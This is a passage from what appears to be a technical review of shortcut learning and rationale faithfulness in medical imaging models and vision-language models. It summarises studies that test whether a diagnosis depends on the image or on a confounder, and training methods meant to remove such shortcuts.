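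Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, measured how much changing one sign in an image can also change others. Their generator had a separate control for each of seven signs on a melanoma checklist, and another network scored the signs in the resulting images. Turning up the pigmentation control raised the pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations, but it raised the score for a different sign, a blue-whitish veil, by 7.2. In one test, about 80% of the generated images had average colors outside the range covering 99% of real images. Correcting the noise from which the generator started reduced that share to between 7% and 13%.

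To test whether an audit with such a generator could still be right, the team trained classifiers to detect a single known sign, using pairs of images that differed in that sign but were similar in the other six. The audit identified the correct sign for all 16 classifiers, while the concept test TCAV did so for 11. An earlier check had failed because of how its classifier was trained. The training images were supposed to differ in the veil, but the veil was so rare in the data that they differed more in blood vessels and pigment network.

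The researchers also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, so they could learn nothing about melanoma from the labels. Still, 13% of the tests on these classifiers found a positive and statistically significant response to one of the controls, and 11 of the 18 responded most strongly to pigmentation. The real melanoma classifiers responded to pigmentation about four times as strongly, which is much better evidence than statistical significance alone. Like the patch in the empty corner, the classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses show how large a response can arise when there is no real effect to detect.

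### Editing the evidence that a rationale cites

Experimenters can edit the visual evidence a vision-language model cites and see whether its response changes. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, using 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relationships. In one photograph, a model identified a racket and cited its strings as evidence. When the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, like a paddle's, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

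A response passes the test if both the answer and the explanation fit the edited image. The answer does not have to change. If the headlights are removed from an image of a car, "car" is still correct, but the explanation must no longer mention the headlights. The deletion tests on written exam questions did not use this criterion.

The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.60, so it failed about 40% of the time. Its score ranged from 0.53 to 0.61 when Ding and colleagues changed the image editor and the language model that chose the edits and judged the responses. Their check on the edits was fairly loose, since it accepted an image in which almost 30% of the pixels outside the target had changed.

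Such a test can catch a model that cites evidence it didn't use, but on the 100 portable films it would edit only the opacity, never the word. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation. Its method finds the part of a medical image that corresponds to each phrase in the answer, disrupts that part and repeats the question. Ding and colleagues accept that passing their test means only that the test found no inconsistency.

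### Measuring how much the whole image matters

Experimenters can also replace the entire image, which requires no theory about which part matters. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked each question with the right image, with a plain gray one, and with a "shuffled" image drawn at random from the same question collection. They defined three measures:

Visual Reliance Score = accuracy with the right image − accuracy with a shuffled image

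Blank Drop = accuracy with the right image − accuracy with a blank image

Image Sensitivity = P(answer with the right image ≠ answer with a shuffled image).

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the small open model from the missing-image experiments, answered 100 questions from each of four medical collections. On one of these, PMC-VQA, it got 50% right with the correct images, 25% with shuffled ones and 29% with blank ones. Its Visual Reliance Score was therefore 50 − 25 = 25 percentage points, and its Blank Drop was 50 − 29 = 21 points. Its Image Sensitivity was 63%, meaning that shuffling the images changed 63 of its 100 answers. The number of correct answers fell by only 25 because some answers went from wrong to right or from one wrong option to another.

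The researchers compared this model with two versions that other developers had trained further by reinforcement learning, one on text-only medical questions and one on medical questions with images. The table gives averages over the four collections.

| Version | Accuracy | Visual Reliance Score | Blank Drop | Image Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 12.7 points | 13.0 points | 48.2% |
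| Trained without images | 56.2% | 10.5 points | 11.5 points | 50.0% |
| Trained with images | 58.8% | 10.0 points | 12.5 points | 39.8% |

The version trained with images was the most accurate but changed its answers least often. Zafar and colleagues conclude that about 60% of its answers ignored the image, but this goes too far because an answer can stay the same even when the model uses the image. If half of the images call for "yes" and half for "no", a model that read every image correctly would give the same answer to two random images half the time. The fall in changed answers from 48% to 40% is better evidence because both versions answered the same questions, though there were only 400 questions.

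The measures can also disagree. On VQA-RAD's radiology questions, training with images raised the Visual Reliance Score from 9 to 17 points but lowered Image Sensitivity from 43% to 29%. Zafar and colleagues give more weight to the lower sensitivity and argue that the model had become less dependent on the image. Another reading is that the model changed its answer less often, but more often for a good reason. The rise in Blank Drop from 10 to 19 points fits that reading.

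On PathVQA, a collection of pathology questions, the version trained without images did better with shuffled images (65%) than with the correct ones (56%). This may be due to chance, because with only 100 questions the 95% confidence interval for the difference (correct minus shuffled) runs from −21 to +5 points. The original model scored 62% with both, but shuffling changed 42% of its answers, so it was responding to the images even though its accuracy stayed the same.

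Zafar and colleagues also counted responses that described something visible in the image but gave the same answer after the swap. These made up 38% to 43% of all responses, depending on the version. In one case, the question asked whether the liver was normal, but the shuffled image was a chest X-ray. The version trained without images responded that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, then described the liver's size and shape as normal. The researchers call all these responses hallucinated visual reasoning, but an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the description was false, because two different scans can both show a normal liver.

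None of the three measures can distinguish disease from a shortcut elsewhere in the image. At the first hospital in the portable-scanner example, a model that reads only the printed word and follows the rule "portable means pneumonia" is right for 80% of patients. When the films are shuffled, the word is unrelated to the patient, and the model is right for 50%. Its Visual Reliance Score is 30 points, higher than any that Zafar and colleagues measured, and its Image Sensitivity is 50%. These scores make the model look well grounded in the image.

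### Decoding signals inside the network

With an open model, researchers can also examine the internal activity behind an answer. Each layer of the network represents a piece of text or image as a long list of numbers, *h*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b).

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers choose *w* and *b* to fit examples with known labels and leave the network unchanged. If the probe then labels new examples correctly, the network's activity contains information about the label.

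*Mirage Probes* used this method to look for answers that came from the text even though the model had an image. Nobody can observe this directly, so the paper used a proxy. It labeled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the image, expressed uncertainty or said it could not answer. It left out ambiguous cases.

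A probe might learn to recognize a question's topic instead. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question, then looked for pairs of versions about the same image that had received different labels. They also trained a text classifier using only the text of the responses. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on the question pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

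| Model and questions | Linear probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 75% | 62% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 65% | 58% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 68% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 72% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 58% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 57% | 45% |

The probes detected a signal that the words alone did not fully explain, though it was weak on several sets. When the researchers trained on all the labeled examples instead of the pairs, the text classifier beat the linear probe on all three sets for Qwen3-VL-32B, scoring 77% to 82% against the probe's 61% to 65%. They also tried a third model, GLM-4.6-flash, but dropped it because it produced too few non-mirage responses.

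Another kind of probe used the difference between the network's activity with and without the image. It was far more accurate, reaching 96% to 97% on the VQA-RAD pairs, but its labels also came from comparing responses with and without the image. A refusal, in which the model says it cannot see an image, contains different words from an answer and so involves different network activity. The probe may have succeeded largely by recognizing refusals.

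*Mirage Probes* suggests that mirages come in two forms. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may build a false image internally and answer as though it had seen it. The evidence is that the signal was clearest on VQA-RAD, where most questions cannot be answered from their wording. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the probes did not reveal an internal picture. Ahmed and colleagues also note that the study had no condition with a wrong image, so it does not show how the signal behaves when a model receives another patient's scan.

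Even a perfectly accurate probe would not show that the model relies on the signal, because a network can encode information it hardly uses, as the chest X-ray models do with sex. The signal could also be a by-product. For example, if models tend to answer easy questions from the text, a probe that detected how easy a question was would predict mirages without detecting their cause.

To test whether the signal causes the model to answer from the text, researchers would have to change the signal while the model was working and see whether it stopped doing so. As a control, they would also need to shift the network's activity by the same amount in a random direction, as Cox and colleagues did with yes-or-no answers. *Mirage Probes* includes no such experiment and calls its central claim correlational. Even if changing the signal had the expected effect, the result could be hard to interpret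 because the same direction in the network's activity may carry other information, just as the pigmentation control in the melanoma audit also changed the veil.

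## Can training remove shortcuts and tie rationales to the image?

Developers who know that a model uses a shortcut can change the training data, the loss or the finished model's scores so that the shortcut no longer helps. For an image classifier, the change has worked if diagnoses stay accurate for patients who have the shortcut feature without the disease, or the disease without the feature. Training a vision-language model may improve its written rationale without changing how it reaches its answer.

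### Balancing the data

In the portable-scanner example, 1,600 training films fit the rule "portable means pneumonia" and 400 break it. If developers include each of those 400 films four times, the two groups are the same size and the word PORTABLE no longer predicts pneumonia. A network that followed the rule would have a higher loss than one that always answered 0.5, so training pushes it away from the rule. Developers can instead multiply the loss on those 400 films by four, which is called reweighting.

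Kina and Petersen describe several variants, including group DRO, which gives more weight to the patient groups on which the network does worst, and Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set. Both need a record of which films contain the shortcut, and some films in which the shortcut and the diagnosis do not occur together. The COVID-19 datasets that took infected and uninfected patients from separate sources had no such films.

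Just Train Twice needs no record of the shortcut. Developers train one network, assume that the shortcut misled it on the films it got wrong, and give those films more weight when they train a second network. But the first network may also get a film wrong because the disease is faint or the label is mistaken.

### Masking and marked regions

Developers can crop out a printed word, but Zech and colleagues found traces that identify the hospital across most of the X-ray film. Covering random patches of a photograph during training is a common way to stop networks from depending on one part of it. According to *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), this method is less suited to medical images, because a patch can hide a small sign of disease and random patches don't target the shortcut.

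A doctor can instead outline the disease, and developers can discourage the network from using anything outside the outline. The best-known method, "right for the right reasons", adds a penalty to the loss. In simplified form,

total loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (∂S/∂xᵢ)²,

where the sum covers the pixels outside the outline, S is the sum of the log probabilities of the possible answers, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The squared terms come from the same kind of gradient as a simple heat map, so the method trains the network to have a heat map that is dark outside the outline.

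The developers don't need to know what the shortcut is, as long as it lies outside the outline. A chest drain over a collapsed lung would escape the penalty because it lies inside the outline. The word PORTABLE might also escape it if the word had already pushed the score to its maximum and left a gradient close to zero.

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested whether better heat maps go with better predictions. In an artificial task, networks had to tell images with one cross from images with two. In the training images, the position of a small box in one of the bottom corners revealed the answer, but the positions were swapped in the test images. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross test images in the wrong order.

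The penalty stopped networks from relying on the box, but training was unstable and the networks never reached the best performance. Another network, trained on images in which the researchers had scrambled everything outside the crosses, did well on the test, but its heat maps still highlighted the box. On X-rays where the hospital or the camera angle predicted the disease, training with outlines also improved performance when the correlation changed, but networks with better heat maps did not reliably diagnose better. A heat map that moves to the right place is therefore weak evidence that a remedy worked.

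### Separating the disease from the confounder

Another approach lets the network recognize the confounder but tries to keep that information away from the diagnosis. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of doing this. Most of their networks reduced each image to four numbers. One pair, z₁, fed a classifier for the disease, and the other pair, z₂, fed a classifier for the confounder. The training loss was

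classification loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how strongly the two pairs depend on each other. The researchers tried three measures: distance correlation, an estimate of mutual information called MINE, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They also tried adversarial training, in which a classifier tries to identify the confounder from the network's internal numbers while the network learns to make it fail.

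They used three datasets, each with one confounder:

- handwritten digits, which networks sorted into low and high, with thin or thick strokes as the confounder
- chest X-rays, on which networks looked for fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the confounder
- retinal scans, on which networks looked for deposits called drusen, with an artificial filter as the confounder.

In training, the confounder matched the label in 95% of images. The table shows the AUC on test images where the correlation was reversed.

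| Training method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| MINE | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with distance correlation was the most consistent choice. MINE did about as well but took 52 minutes to train on the chest X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for the combination. On those X-rays, rebalancing alone was practically as good as the combination, since the difference between their scores (0.84 and 0.85) was much smaller than the variation between training runs. The combination's clearest advantage was on the retinal scans, where the confounder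 was artificial.

The researchers also checked how well a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the two numbers meant for the disease. It was right 85% of the time with ordinary training, 67% with rebalancing and 54% with the combination, compared with 50% for guessing. The network trained with rebalancing alone kept more information about sex than the one trained with the combination, but it diagnosed about equally well.

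How much the remedies helped depended on the strength of the correlation. On the digits, they made little difference when the confounder matched the label in 85% of images or fewer. At 98%, the best methods raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.30. On the retinal scans, gains appeared at about 90% and reached 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%. On the chest X-rays, several methods already helped between 70% and 85%, perhaps because fluid around the lungs is harder to recognize than a digit, which makes a model more likely to rely on a shortcut.

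Every experiment had one confounder, and the researchers knew what it was. Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to another shortcut after developers remove one, as Hill's team saw with the knee X-rays.

### Correcting the scores

Kina and Petersen propose leaving the network as it is and correcting its scores for each group of patients. In the portable-scanner example, the starting odds were 4 to 1 on the ward and 1 to 4 in the clinic. The network that also recognized an opacity gave odds of 16 to 1 on the ward and 1 to 1 in the clinic. Dividing these by each group's starting odds gives 4 to 1 in both places, so the scanner no longer affects the result.

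On their chest-drain benchmark, this kind of correction raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 on films where the drain conflicted with the diagnosis. On films where it matched, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, because the drain no longer helped. The network had evidently learned some signs of pneumothorax, but the drain had been outweighing them. Retraining the last layer raised the harmonic mean of the two AUCs from 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.73 for the correction. The test set had only 100 films.

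The correction can't help a network that learned only the shortcut, because dividing out the starting odds would give every patient the same score.

### Which remedies require a known shortcut?

| Remedy | What developers need |
|---|---|
| Rebalancing, Group DRO, separating features, adversarial training | A record of the shortcut for the training images |
| Retraining the last layer | A small set of images balanced for the shortcut |
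| Correcting the scores | A record of the shortcut for a validation set and for every new patient |
| Cropping or covering a mark | The mark's location |
| Penalizing or scrambling everything outside an outline | Outlines of the disease, and a shortcut that lies outside them |
| Just Train Twice | No record of the shortcut, but a first network whose errors reveal it |

### Teaching a model to point

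Vision-language models can learn from cases in which doctors drew a box around the relevant part of a scan and wrote down their reasoning. Training rewards the model for reproducing the doctor's box, description and diagnosis, but it usually doesn't test whether the model's diagnosis depends on what is inside the box.

Even after a model has boxed and described an opacity on one of the portable-scanner films, reading the word PORTABLE can improve its prediction, because pneumonia is still more likely if the film comes from the ward. Training therefore rewards the model for using the word. Its rationale would become more plausible but still not mention the scanner. To find out whether the answer depends on the cited region, experimenters have to change that region and run the model again.

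### Marked regions in brain scans

*S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 12,000 brain MRI slices with reasoning from doctors. For each slice, a model learns to write the coordinates of boxes around the relevant regions, a description of what they show, a grade on a standard scale and a diagnosis of no, mild or moderate dementia. Training uses the usual penalty for language models, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the next word of the doctors' text.

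| Model | Accuracy, trained on diagnoses only | Accuracy, trained on boxes and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExGra-Med | 49.4% | 60.4% |
| LLaVA-Med | 46.8% | 55.7% |
| MedGemma | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 50.5% | 53.4% |

The 1,542 test slices came from only nine patients, so the gains are less certain than the number of slices suggests.

Grounding was measured as the overlap between the model's boxes and the doctors'. ExGra-Med scored 25.3% when it trained on the doctors' data, compared with 4.3% when it trained on boxes and reasoning written by GPT-4.1. The doctors' data clearly taught it to point more accurately, but the overlap is still low.

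Le-Duc and colleagues then gave ExGra-Med some of the correct steps and had it complete the rest. Correct boxes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, while correct boxes and descriptions raised it to 99%. The diagnosis therefore depended heavily on the written description and little on the box coordinates. The 99% accuracy is a poor measure of how well the model read the scan, because a doctor's description such as "no atrophy" nearly reveals the diagnosis.

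They also retrained the model with boxes from other images. Accuracy was 60.4% with the correct boxes, 55.4% with the wrong boxes, and 44.4% with no boxes. The wrong boxes produced 11 of the 16 points that the correct boxes added, so much of the benefit evidently didn't require a box to match the scan. This may be partly because dementia affects similar areas in most patients, so another patient's box often lands near the right place.

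Accuracy was 73% with the correct boxes drawn on the image and 62% with their coordinates given as text, which suggests that the model can make some use of a highlighted region. The researchers did not erase the regions that the model cited, so the study doesn't show whether its answers came to depend on them. The tests they ran suggest that it learned to name regions more than to use them.

### Practice at correcting flawed reasoning

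In *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model, MedCausalX, on sound and flawed versions of the same case. To make the flawed versions, they moved or resized the box around a structure, or attached the wrong finding to the right place. The model learned to write a flawed chain of reasoning and then a corrected one. In a later stage, it learned to prefer corrected chains to faulty ones. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for a correct answer, the required format and consistency between steps, which GPT-4o judged.

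Across four sets of medical image questions, MedCausalX was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the best competing model. Its hallucination rate, the share of things it mentioned that appeared in neither the image nor the reference answer, was 36.4%, compared with 47.1%. Grounding, again measured by the overlap of boxes, was 44.7% when the model had to find one region, compared with 42.7% for the strongest competitor, and 36.0% when it had to find several, compared with 31.6%.

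The flawed versions don't closely resemble shortcuts. A model that relies on a scanner's marker can still draw the box in the right place and name the right finding. The altered boxes also had to overlap the originals by more than 70%, so many still covered most of the correct anatomy. GPT-4o's reward for consistency favors a chain whose steps follow from one another, and the steps can do so without mentioning the scanner.

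Lin and colleagues compared the model's boxes, text and answers with references, and radiologists rated its localization and descriptions. None of these tests changed the cited region to see whether the answer changed. The results are good evidence that the rationales became more accurate, but they do not show whether the answers came to depend on what the rationales cite.

### Rewarding an answer that changes with the image

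CORAL, by contrast, makes the image swap part of the training. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = 1 if the answer is correct + 0.5 if the answer changes when the image is swapped.

The replacement image looked similar but had a different correct answer in the dataset. A model that answers from the wording alone would give the same answer for both images and miss the bonus.

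The researchers tested the model on 400 questions from four medical collections. To measure grounding, they compared the answers it gave when shown the right image, a blank image, a shuffled image and no image.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with the correct image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Right, with a shuffled image | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| Right, with a blank image | 43.5% | 51.0% |
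| Right, with no image | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Wrong with the correct image but right with a shuffled one | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Same answer with the correct and shuffled images | 51.8% | 69.8% |

Accuracy rose by 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5). Zafar and colleagues also emphasize that the share of answers that were right only with the shuffled image fell from 14% to 6%. Some of that fall occurred because the model changed its answers less often, which they acknowledge is unfavorable, since they had trained it to change its answers when the image changed.

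With CORAL, accuracy without an image rose by about 16 points, more than twice the gain with the correct image. The advantage of having the correct image over no image shrank from 22 points to 12.5, though its advantage over a blank image hardly changed. CORAL made the model more accurate, but the evidence that it made the model rely more on the image is weak.

How the researchers chose replacement images may partly explain this. Each replacement image's "different" answer was for its own question, so the correct answer to the original question may often have stayed the same. Some pairs had a similarity of 1.00 and may have been the same image with another question. In those cases, the bonus rewarded a change that the image didn't justify.

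It is also unclear what input the model received in the shuffled condition. Zafar and colleagues describe cutting each image into patches and rearranging them. But their figures for the original model match those in *Beyond Accuracy*, an earlier paper from the same group, which described replacing the image with a different one.

This study tested the model by intervening on the whole image. CORAL gives short answers without rationales, so there was no cited region to test.

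### Erasing the marked region

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ViCoR*, came closer to the test that the other studies lack. Their method selects training cases by calculating how each case would change the model's weights with its real image and with an average of all the images. A case gets a low score if the two changes are nearly the same, because the model could learn the answer from the text. The researchers then trained on a varied 20% of the cases, favoring those with high scores and clear answers. One model, Qwen3-VL-4B, averaged 65.5% on four outside benchmarks after training on this selection, compared with 62.3% after training on all the cases.

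A test of whether the answers depended on the evidence used 362 questions that every model in the comparison had answered correctly. For the model trained on the ViCoR selection, covering the region that annotators had marked as the evidence made 26.3% of the answers wrong, while covering a background region of the same size made 16.9% wrong. The difference is 9.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 9.6. The estimate is close to the top of that interval, so the true difference may well be smaller. For models trained on all the data or on other selections, the intervals included zero.

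This is the best evidence among these studies that training can make answers depend more on the relevant part of a scan. The effect was modest, since almost three-quarters of the answers were still correct when the evidence was covered. The researchers covered the region annotators had marked rather than the one the model cited in its rationale, so they did not test whether the rationales were faithful.

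*Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) uses such edits to create the labels. Software alters regions of an image until a model's answer to a question shifts, and another model then trains on the regions that mattered. This improved results over standard training, although the software found a usable region for only about 40% of images. In diagnosis, the method could pass a shortcut from one model to the next. If the model that supplies the labels relies on the word PORTABLE, the software will mark the corner of the film as the evidence, and the next model will learn to look there.
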